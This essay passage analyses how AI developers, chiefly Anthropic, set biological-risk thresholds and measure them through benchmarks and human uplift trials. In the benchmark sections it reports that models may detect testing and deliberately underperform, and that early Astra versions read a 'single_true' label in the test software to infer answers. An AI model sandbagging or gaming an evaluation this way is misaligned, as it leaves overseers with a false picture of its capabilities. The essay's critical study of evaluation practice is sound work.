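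CBRN-3 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the classifiers on Opus 4 at first blocked only material relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic considered extending them to some of the others. It does not explain in its report why it started with biology.

### How an inconclusive test becomes a trigger

Suppose Anthropic tests a new model under version 2.2 by asking it difficult questions about viruses. If the model does badly, that supports the case that it is safe. If it does well, Anthropic still does not know whether the model could help a novice make a weapon, but it has lost one of its main arguments for safety and must add safeguards unless it finds another.

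If the same model broke into test systems that no earlier model had been able to break into, version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to document the result and continue its assessment. Anthropic could have restricted the model but would not have had to, because there was no hacking threshold for the model to cross. The hacking test could therefore have less effect on safeguards than the biology test, even if it were a much better measure.

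Once a domain has a threshold, poor measurement increases protection, because Anthropic has to act on risks it cannot rule out. This differs from the mechanism in the streetlight explanation. When Anthropic is writing the policy, however, poor measurement can reduce protection, because a domain the company does not understand well enough may get no threshold. Any measurement bias in version 2.2 would therefore have entered when Anthropic decided which domains to include. It based that decision on commissioned research, expert forecasters, discussions with specialists and other companies, and internal debate. None of these sources depends on an easy test, although experts and forecasters can have a streetlight bias of their own.

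Cost may also have mattered at this stage. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic later argued its old policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The same incentive could discourage a company from setting a threshold that its models are about to reach. Anthropic sells its models largely to programmers, and a rule requiring strict safeguards whenever Anthropic could not rule out dangerous hacking skill might have affected a lot of ordinary work. The biological safeguards were affordable by comparison, and in 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost. There is no direct evidence that cost kept hacking off the list of thresholds, but cost would explain the policy at least as well as difficulty of measurement does.

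### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because the thresholds had not worked as it had hoped. It had expected that crossing one would be a clear event that it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it had models that had clearly approached a threshold, but it could not tell whether they had passed it.

Anthropic uses biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run "quickly and easily", so it could no longer argue strongly that their biological risk was low, but these results were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic looked for better evidence and supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they are finished.

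This behavior fits an explanation based on severity better than one based on ease of measurement, since Anthropic recognized that the quick tests had saturated and helped pay for a slower, more expensive one.

The ambiguity made little difference to Anthropic's own biological safeguards, because doubt was enough to keep them on. It mattered more outside the company, because Anthropic's uncertainty made what it called a "weak external case" for action by others. A government asked to regulate biological misuse would reasonably want more than a developer's statement that it can no longer prove its product safe.

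Anthropic's experience with AI research shows how much the rule depended on judgment. Version 2.2 had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did not say it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It did publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The threshold would have required much of this anyway, so the practical difference was small. Still, when Anthropic had a subjective judgment it believed, it was willing to rely on it to keep a model below a threshold.

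### What has a threshold now

Two weeks later, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which replaced its promise of escalating levels of safeguards for future models with a table of thresholds. For each threshold, the table lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Four minor revisions followed. The latest appears to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

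| Risk | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, shared with nuclear and radiological weapons | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | The same two thresholds | No threshold |
| Hacking | No threshold, "ongoing assessment" | No threshold, no assessment listed |
| Persuasion | A footnote | No mention as a misuse risk |
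| Automated research | Two thresholds, for AI research | One threshold, for research in several fields |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Considered under AI research | One threshold |

Biological and chemical weapons are now the only kind of misuse with thresholds of their own. The lower threshold still concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for it. This commitment solves the problem of the saturated tests because Anthropic no longer needs a new test result to justify keeping the safeguards.

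The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. In February, a model would have crossed it by significantly helping a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since a revision in May, the model has to be able to replace the scarce expertise that such a team would otherwise get by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon only has to be capable of damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic adopted this threshold even though it would be very hard to test directly whether a model can replace such a specialist. The change also partly addresses Sørensen's criticism that developers build their guardrails against novices, since Anthropic plans to extend its protections to more uses of its models once they reach this level.

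Hacking and persuasion have no row in the table, and Anthropic does not explain why. It says only that the policy focuses on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, while its usage policy and its research on societal impacts cover other concerns. A footnote defines catastrophic risks as the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Separate documents cover risks that the law requires the company to assess. Anthropic most likely doubts that hacking or persuasion alone would cause a catastrophe of this size. An election distorted by propaganda might destabilize a country without meeting the definition, and it might also fall outside OpenAI's definition, which measures harm in deaths and dollars.

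In the same rewrite, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds, again without stating a reason. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now consider them unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through AI. OpenAI had cited physical barriers and the secrecy of the subject when it demoted nuclear risk, and Anthropic may have had similar reasons. Anthropic may also have wanted the wording to match its practice, since its first classifiers had covered only biological weapons.

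Anthropic does say in one place that ease of assessment affected its choice of what to evaluate. Its threshold for automated research covers any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. But for now it evaluates only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". Its other two reasons are that AI research probably suits the models' current strengths and that faster AI progress could bring on all the other threats very quickly.

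This is a mild, openly stated form of the streetlight effect. It affects which field Anthropic tests under a heading it had already chosen, similar to the use of novices in biology trials. Neither case shows that Anthropic put biology on the list and left persuasion off because biology is easier to test. The row on sabotage by misaligned AI is evidence against that stronger claim, since Anthropic added it while warning that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate the tests.

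Anthropic has also found it harder than it hoped to define a threshold for AI research. It has revised the threshold twice since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the current wording, models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim in February that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

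### The August 2026 Risk Report

Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The second, published on August 14, 2026, is 186 pages long and covers events up to July 15. Its threat models are misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

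More than a year after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still had not established that its models could give novices dangerous help. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company acts as though its models have crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not the one for novel weapons. Anthropic rated both risks low.

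Tests of AI research had run into the same problem as the quick biology tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that, for an unreleased model, the company's "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer captured increases in capability. This made Anthropic less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's summary, says that Anthropic still kept its rating for automated research at low.

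When tests saturated in biology, Anthropic assumed that its models had crossed a threshold, but when they saturated in AI research, it kept its rating and expressed less confidence in it. One reason for the difference is that version 3.4 no longer commits Anthropic to treating a threshold as crossed whenever it cannot rule that out. The AI research threshold counts as met only if the company *determines* that it is. Anthropic still recommends that developers across the industry should have to make a strong argument for safety, but it does not commit itself to that standard unconditionally.

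The August report also revealed a failure in the biological safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with Claude from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and after disclosing it, revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The danger may have been small, since contractors are presumably easier to trace than anonymous users. But the episode shows a weakness in judging a company's protection by its policy, because Anthropic had spent years measuring what its models could do in biology and still went eleven months without checking well enough whether its main filter was on.

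Anthropic's risk report did not include hacking among its core threat models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found this odd. He understood the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough on its own, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with it in practice.

Anthropic also acts against hacking and influence operations outside its policy's thresholds. In April 2026, less than two months after hacking disappeared from the policy, the company limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Version 2.2 of the policy had listed this among the measures Anthropic would consider. The company also investigates people who use its models for cyberattacks and influence operations. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much more harm each attacker did with AI, based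 on the speed, scale and depth of the attack. A risk without a threshold can therefore still get strong safeguards and serious attempts at measurement. However, Anthropic decides case by case when to restrict a model for its hacking ability, and its policy sets no level of ability at which it would have to.

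## Biology question tests and what their scores show

Many of the quick biology tests that AI developers run are knowledge benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer scores. In a June 2025 review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg found that such benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The streetlight explanation starts from these easy-to-run proxies, so it matters how much their scores indicate about danger and what developers do with them.

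### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The test measures whether a model can work out what went wrong in a failed virology experiment, as an experienced colleague would. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, exam-style questions miss this skill because researchers pick up much of the knowledge behind it in lab meetings and hallway conversations and rarely write it down.

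SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six years. Sixty-eight of them together wrote more than 500 questions, drawing on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, about two-thirds of which include an image. They concern methods with both legitimate and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out material it judged too hazardous.

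Each question describes a laboratory scenario and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets a question right only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, and its score is the share of questions it gets right. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question right about once in 1,000.

The strict scoring can show improvements that an easier format misses. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used the easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 tied with its predecessor o1 at 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that SecureBio later tested both models under the strict rule, and that o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

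To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to the areas they considered their strongest. They averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access. SecureBio thinks this is because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts matched that consensus less often than SecureBio had expected. Models may do better because their training text contains the views of the whole field. SecureBio also found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and once models outperform the experts, it is hard to know whether the models or the key is right.

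Models quickly outscored the experts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to beat the median virologist, more than a year before SecureBio published the test. The table shows some later results. OpenAI reported the last figure itself. The others are SecureBio's, including those from its assessment of GPT-5.5 and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Model | Released or tested | VCT score | Experts outperformed |
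|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | All |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% | Not reported |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have reached a similar level. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test. Experts scored 21.1% on these questions and the best model scored 56.4%.

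### Two older tests

Ho and Berg found that developers most often used the VCT and parts of two other public benchmarks, both from 2024. One of these, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its original purpose was to support research on "unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the questions resemble laboratory work, and Ho and Berg thought many of them read like a science quiz.

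LAB-Bench, from the research organization FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant in biology. In one part, ProtocolQA, the model reads published laboratory procedures with errors inserted and must say how to fix the results. Ho and Berg doubted that these errors resemble real mistakes. They also noted that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

Both tests had largely saturated by mid-2025. On WMDP, o1 scored around 87% against an expert baseline of 60%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). On ProtocolQA, o3 scored 78% against an expert average of 79%. But saturation depends on the format as well as the subject. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the ProtocolQA questions so that models must write their own answers, and on this version Astra, a much newer model than o3, scored 41%, compared with 54% for the 80th-percentile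 expert.

The VCT has not saturated in the same way, because even the best models get more than 40% of the questions wrong and newer models still tend to score higher. However, the test can no longer give its most reassuring result, which was that a leading model scored lower than virologists.

### Why developers use them

The most obvious advantage of question tests is their low cost. A SecureBio researcher estimates in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large enough trial with human participants costs millions. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of what developing one does, so a developer can compare every release with earlier models and with experts.

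A shared test is also convenient for the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* says the forum supported the VCT's development through its work with the AI Safety Fund. TakeoverBench chose the VCT for its *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks model scores, because Anthropic had described the test as "shared across major labs" through the forum. SecureBio's public dashboard for its combined biology index covers models from nine companies.

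This evidence fits the first two links of the streetlight chain, in which a proxy that is easy to measure yields a number that a company can report. The third link, in which the number supports a threshold, fits the order of events less well. OpenAI set its first biological thresholds in December 2023, before anyone had published the VCT, WMDP or LAB-Bench, so these tests cannot have been the reason for those thresholds, although OpenAI may have expected that biology questions would be easy to write. The industry's support for the VCT suggests that companies worried about biology first and then paid for a better way to measure it.

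### From a score to an attack

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefense for about 15 years, recently reviewed the research on these tests. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes his main theme as how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The distance is easier to see if the path from a high score to an attack by a novice is broken into steps:

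1. The model knows the relevant biology.
2. A person without much training can draw that knowledge out of the model and use it.
3. The person can do the laboratory work.
4. The person can get the materials, equipment and space without being caught.
5. The person wants to cause mass harm and keeps trying.

All three tests measure the first step, which is what a model knows. WMDP covers textbook knowledge, LAB-Bench covers knowledge for general biology research, and the VCT covers practical knowledge of how virology experiments go wrong. Ho and Berg considered the VCT by far the most informative of the three. It comes closest to the third step because its questions are about problems that arise in real laboratories, but it does not measure what anyone can do with a model's advice.

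The second step is harder than it looks, because an expert wrote every question. The model receives a clear description of the experiment with the details that matter, whereas a novice might not know which details to mention or even notice that something had gone wrong. SecureBio accepts that asking such questions takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which people then most need an expert. This is plausible, but a question test cannot confirm it. SecureBio also asked some of the virologists who took the test whether a model that matched their performance would speed up their research. Almost all said yes, though none of them was using language models at work.

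Skeptics usually emphasize the third and fourth steps most. Some laboratory skill is physical and comes only from practice, and Ho and Berg note that multiple-choice tests generally cannot measure it. They think the objection is somewhat overstated, since virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles. On materials and equipment, they found that existing tests barely covered access to a laboratory, if at all. People who worry more about AI could answer that many people already have such access.

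No test of a model can measure the fifth step, since it concerns people's intentions. AI Frontiers nevertheless argues that virologist-level models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". Only a few hundred people have trained in top virology programs, it reasons, while hundreds of millions could use a chatbot, and some of those users are bound to have worse intentions. This argument assumes the second and third steps, because it works only if a model's answers give a user something close to a virologist's skill. The VCT result alone does not support that assumption.

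Ho and Berg concluded that the tests available in 2025 were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to activate its ASL-3 safeguards, because the tests left the danger plausible.

### Tests as a way of ruling risk out

SecureBio defends its tests by placing them in a hierarchy of evidence. Theoretical arguments rank lowest because they are easy to make but rarely persuade a skeptic. Tests of models come next, followed by trials that measure whether people do better with a model's help. Real attacks or near misses would be the most conclusive evidence, though investigators might still struggle to show that AI had made the difference. The SecureBio researcher compares model tests to laboratory studies of a new drug, which come before trials in patients and cannot replace them.

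In SecureBio's account, a test is more useful when a model fails it than when it passes. Each step on the path to a biological weapon is necessary, so a model that clearly lacks the knowledge being tested is unlikely to help much with the rest. Anthropic relied on this asymmetry in version 2.2 of its policy, and Ho and Berg also describe it. SecureBio makes and runs these tests, so it has an interest in defending them, but the logic is sound and does not require a test to closely resemble an attack.

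However, a model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. SecureBio warns that users with time and resources may get more out of a model than a standard test does, and that a model might detect that it is being tested and deliberately perform below its ability. It considers a false reassurance far worse than a false alarm. To guard against Goodhart's law, SecureBio forbids companies from training on its questions and gives them only summary scores, so that they cannot target particular tasks.

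Refusals also make scores harder to interpret, because a model trained to avoid dangerous topics will decline some questions it could have answered. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63% if refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if they count as right ones, so whether it was above the threshold depended on the scoring method. OpenAI uses the higher figure, which is the cautious choice.

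The best models now outperform every virologist who took the VCT, so the test can no longer rule out dangerous capability in them. A developer that chose tests for convenience would keep running such tests anyway. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests that OpenAI uses for its High level, and the company treated the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI believes that two of those tests may have saturated and had already said so in its report on GPT-5.6, but it ran them again for Astra and was still only considering whether to retire them.

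For its Critical level, OpenAI retired two tests and added three that use unpublished laboratory data, including the SHP2 test. Astra scored well below the thresholds on all three. One retired test gave models five proteins and asked which would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the models how many answers were correct, but some early versions of Astra inferred the number from a label in the test's software containing "single_true". A company interested only in convenient numbers could have avoided the effort of replacing such tests, but the new ones are still automated proxies.

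### What developers report

A score in a system card is useful to outsiders only if they know how the developer produced it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. Under the standard, developers should state which threat a test is relevant to and what result would rule the danger in or out. They should also provide an example question, the scoring method, an account of how they tried to bring out the model's full ability, the uncertainty in the score, and a human baseline or a reason for not having one. Finally, they should explain how the results led to their conclusion about risk. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a report could meet the standard and still describe a poor test.

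The comparison of three reports from spring 2025, all written before the standard existed, found that each had useful details the others lacked. Between them, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, but none came close to that for any single test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 criteria for any one test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most five. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models, which made the results look like a modest improvement. When the reviewers added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, a much more worrying result.

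None of the three reports gave an example question, fully described how the developer had prompted the model, or stated concretely what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. The last omission matters most for the streetlight explanation, because without that information outsiders cannot tell how much the scores influenced the decision. Reporting has since improved in some respects. In its report on Astra, OpenAI gives an indicative threshold for each of the four tests at its High level and explains where each threshold came from.

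Companies' results are still hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and recommends a standard format for reporting uplift. The problem affects even the VCT, the closest thing the industry has to a common test. OpenAI reported 55.8% for Astra on the original 322 questions, some with images, and also gave a figure of 63.1% that counts refusals as correct. Reflection AI reported 52% for its Beam model on 107 text-only questions from the revised version, with refusals counted as wrong. These scores are not a ranking, because they come from different questions and scoring rules. SecureBio's public dashboard avoids this problem by running every model in the same way.

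STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks so far. McCaslin and colleagues say extending it to hacking or AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward, but they don't mention persuasion among their examples. It is not clear that anyone has published an equally detailed standard for hacking or persuasion, although more general proposals for documenting AI tests could apply to both. The need extends beyond biology. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain in their reports why strong results indicate safety, for hacking as well as biological threats.

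McCaslin and colleagues started with chemistry and biology partly because national security and law enforcement agencies had already studied chemical and biological weapons, and partly because there seemed to be more agreement on capability thresholds than in many other domains. Here too, the thresholds came before the improvement in measurement. But a reporting standard also makes biology easier for regulators to supervise and companies to document, so it could draw more effort to biology even if convenience played no part in the original choice.

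## Trials of whether AI helps people do biology

Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Unlike question tests, they can test whether novices can get useful knowledge out of a model and whether they can then do the laboratory work.

In some trials people write a plan, in others they solve biology problems at a computer, and in a few they work in a laboratory. Recent trials of the first two kinds found that models help a lot. The largest known laboratory trial, whose tasks are much closer to what an attacker would have to do, found no clear benefit.

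### Plans on paper

RAND, a US research organization, and OpenAI both published trials in early 2024. RAND had 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than those written without a model, and plans written with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

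OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Answers were more accurate with access to GPT-4, by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

In 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. People with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer mistakes serious enough to ruin the plan. Anthropic thought its result differed from an earlier null result because models had improved so much since late 2023. Removing the safeguards may also have helped.

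The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group in the trial had only 8 to 10 people and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed no human uplift trials for the six other developers it covered in July 2025, so it evidently did not count OpenAI's older study. If most developers were relying on automated tests at that point, their behavior fits the streetlight explanation better than Anthropic's does.

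Anthropic has since tested trained biologists instead of novices. In April 2026 it reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with PhDs, but no weapons expertise, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview users also wrote significantly better protocols than the six people who had only the internet. But Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 mistakes notable, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

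In a previous trial, ten people using the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal mistakes, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. They could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but with groups of ten the difference could easily be luck.

The strongest sign that models can replace specialist knowledge came from a defensive exercise. In June 2026 Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models and asked each pair to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. All the pairs had access to Claude Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed every specialist pair. The pairs took 16 hours to produce plans that the graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

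The exercise had no group working without the model, so that estimate is less reliable than one based on such a comparison. The ranking also changed when Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs. The specialists came out slightly ahead, although the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Anthropic's other evidence also depends on the judgment of a few people. Three chemistry experts probed Mythos 5.1 for dangerous help. Two rated it as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero out of four.

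Even a perfect plan would not show that its writer could carry it out. Anthropic made this point about the virus protocol, because the laboratory work is difficult even for experts.

### Problems at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Most of the researchers were from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They used eight sets of problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

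Ten of the participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's work with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long task, either with models or without.

Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Most of them reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards at the time.

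The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no access to models, while the novices had ample time. The main result, which compares novices with and without models, does not have this problem, but it has smaller ones. The participants knew which group they were in, and a few found some of the public questions online.

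A more important limit is that the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the novices were not using the models as well as they could, which seems right. But it also means that a novice could do well by copying the model's answers. Where a model can do the whole task itself, a high score on a question test almost guarantees a large uplift, as long as people trust the model. The trial is good evidence that people can get answers to well-written questions, but it can't show whether they could use those answers in a laboratory.

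### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Until 2025, public studies of hands-on work were rare and tiny. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory tasks, some using Claude and some only the internet. It found no evidence that Claude improved performance. Both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn from colleagues, was less of a barrier than many experts thought. The pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to establish much more.

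The nonprofit Active Site ran a far larger trial from June to August 2025, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and the pandemic-prevention group Sentinel Bio. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the results. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Active Site paid participants in both groups by the hour to attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

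The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. They received no biology training beyond safety rules. They received a goal for each task and had to work out how to reach it and which supplies to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

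Together, the tasks imitated the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Active Site's main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If the models made no difference, a result at least this favorable to them would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

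The models seemed to help with parts of the work. On a task that involved keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but that was one of many comparisons. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

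Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. People who used the models more did not do better on the cell task.

### How much the null result rules out

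Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead of the internet group. The data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or more than doubling it.

When planning the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, many more than did. About 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference between those rates. But only about 7% of the internet group completed the tasks, which made the trial much less sensitive. If access to models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If access had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

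The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with roughly an 85% chance that language models help at least a little. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main outcome because the researchers chose it after the trial, but it uses much more of the data, including many more successes.

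The trial shows fairly well that the models did not turn novices into competent virologists over one summer, but it does not show that the models were useless. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly says that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

Even so, most specialists had not expected this result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 people who predicted the result before they saw it. The respondents were 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

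| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all groups | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so this may not mean much. The experts overestimated what novices could do, both with and without AI. Such errors matter because companies and governments often rely on expert judgment where they have no measurements.

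The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and more restrictive in others. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not make anyone combine them into a complete project. But the participants worked alone, could not study at home and had only eight weeks, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker might use the models better and for longer.

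### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The models may have helped so little because the novices lacked manual skill, in which case better models might not change the result much. But if the novices failed because the models gave them bad advice, the next generation of models could produce a very different result.

In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published a reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, that supports the second explanation more than the original paper did. They studied the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the group with models, focusing on one core task. The task began with choosing which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use, which people could do entirely at a computer.

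In the original data, 60 people in the model group requested materials for this task, and 56 of them appeared to request the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. It therefore looked as though nearly four in five of those 56 had known what to do but failed at the lab work, which would make manual skill the main obstacle.

However, the notebooks show that many of the 56 who requested the right pieces also requested others, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 participants used a combination that could not work, and another four had the right pieces but chose an unsuitable method. The other 29 made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% calculated from all 56.

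Rodriguez and colleagues say that the rate could be as high as 41%, since the people who chose badly might have failed the lab work anyway. The 29 may also have been more careful or more able than the rest. Because these figures cover only the people who had models, they help explain why so many failed but do not measure uplift, so they do not change the trial's main result.

The conversations also showed that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also handled badly worded requests much worse. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial with current models could find greater uplift. This seems likely, although they have shown only that the advice has improved and have not shown that novices now succeed more often. SecureBio already had a view on the question, having argued that people exaggerate the barrier posed by tacit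 knowledge.

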